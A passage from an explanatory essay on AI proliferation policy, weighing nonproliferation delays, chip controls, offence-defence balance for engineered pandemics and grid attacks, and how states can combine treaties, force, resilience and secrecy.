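Governments can accept that a model will eventually spread and still try to delay it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that nonproliferation is not a permanent answer to misuse, and they want governments to use the time it gains to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. That time may be short, since open-weight models currently take about three to ten months to match the best closed models on sale.

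Some defences can be put in place within that period. The maker of a web browser that updates itself can fix a flaw and reach most users in days or weeks. Power and water systems are much harder to fix, because many can't stop running for repairs and some rely on software whose maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues write that these systems can go years or even decades without updates. Damaged transformers in the power grid can also take years to replace.

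Preparing for a pandemic takes longer still. Britain approved the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. Scientists can't start on a vaccine against an engineered pathogen until they know what it is, but they can build factories, plan trials and set up systems to detect new diseases in advance. This work takes years, so a delay of a few months helps a government most if it has already started preparing.

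The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI ability has also fallen about 13-fold a year, which limits how long chip controls can hold back an ability that already exists. If terrorists would need 10,000 chips to reproduce a dangerous model today, they would need about 60 in two years at that rate. Chip controls can still delay the spread of each new ability when it first appears, but a government using them has to keep preparing for the abilities that leading developers will have next.

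### When attacking is easier than defending

The strongest objection to accepting diffusion is that some attacks may be much easier to launch than to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an engineered disease spreads while scientists look for a treatment, and that many viruses still have no cure. They add that someone attacking the power grid needs only one flaw, while the defenders have to find them all. They also note that America's Strategic Defense Initiative spent heavily on intercepting nuclear missiles but never came close to an impenetrable shield. They conclude that people should share technology freely when it favours defence, but not when it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

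Suppose an engineered virus infects 100 people and the number of infections doubles every week. After 26 doublings, or about six months, it would have reached most of the world. A real epidemic slows down sooner, as people become immune or avoid each other, but the first COVID-19 vaccine took well over six months to approve.

Defenders of resilience can reply that a defence may be worth having even if it only slows an attack. If masks, testing and better ventilation made infections double every two weeks instead of every week, 26 doublings would take a year instead of six months. A vaccine might then arrive before most people caught the disease.

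Fearon raises a different doubt about how easy the attack would be. Someone who learns how to make a chemical or biological agent still has to produce and deliver it on a large scale, which is difficult and easier for the authorities to detect. Experts also disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. But Fearon makes an exception for highly infectious agents that spread by themselves, because they would not need large-scale production. The exception covers the case that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues, so his reply is more reassuring about ordinary biological and chemical weapons than about an engineered pandemic.

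The best reply builds on Sytsma's argument for controlling what people need to cause harm with a model. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, already screen customers to keep dangerous sequences from them. Such controls would work against someone with a stolen copy, a downloaded model or no AI at all. But they also have gaps. Fearon notes that wide access to biology brings enormous benefits, and warns that governments would find forbidden work very hard to detect, much harder than nuclear material.

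Accepting diffusion is a poor policy for a model that could guide a non-expert through making a pandemic pathogen, at least until detection, vaccines and controls on materials are much better. It is more reasonable for models that help hackers attack software that companies can update quickly. Governments could keep the first kind of model closed and let the second spread after a delay. They would have to test each model for specific abilities, but could then concentrate enforcement on the few models that defenders couldn't handle.

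### Which courses a state can combine

| Course | When it makes sense | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits on weights and chips | Few holders, and a danger that needs many chips | After a public leak, if a few servers are enough to cause harm |
| Joint force against states that refuse | Few holders, with the United States and China on the same side | When the holder has nuclear weapons, or one of the two leaders cheats |
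| Acceptance and resilience | The ability will soon be common anyway, and defenders can repair or limit the damage | When an attack spreads faster than any defence |

A state can take different approaches to different models, or change its approach as a model spreads. It might guard a new model's weights, publish the model once defenders have had time to prepare, and reserve the threat of joint force for any project large enough to build a far more powerful successor.

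Many forms of resilience are compatible with the other strategies. Vaccine factories and repaired software protect a country whether the attacker stole a model or downloaded it, and they don't threaten anyone. A government can also start on them without its rival's consent. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller singles out the ability to trace hidden attacks as useful under any strategy. It would help a coalition identify whom to punish and help a state that prefers restraint avoid false accusations.

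Protecting the AI industry is harder to combine with the other options. Mueller points out that a state can't do everything possible to protect its projects and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Underground data centres would suit the Rideout strategy but weaken the threat of force held in reserve under the draft treaty.

Secrecy causes a more serious conflict. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that a surprise attack could not destroy it, while chip tracking and the draft treaty require states to declare their data centres and let inspectors in. Dispersal alone might be compatible with inspections, since a country can declare many small sites instead of one big one. But a government that had spent years hiding data centres would struggle to convince its rivals that it had declared them all.
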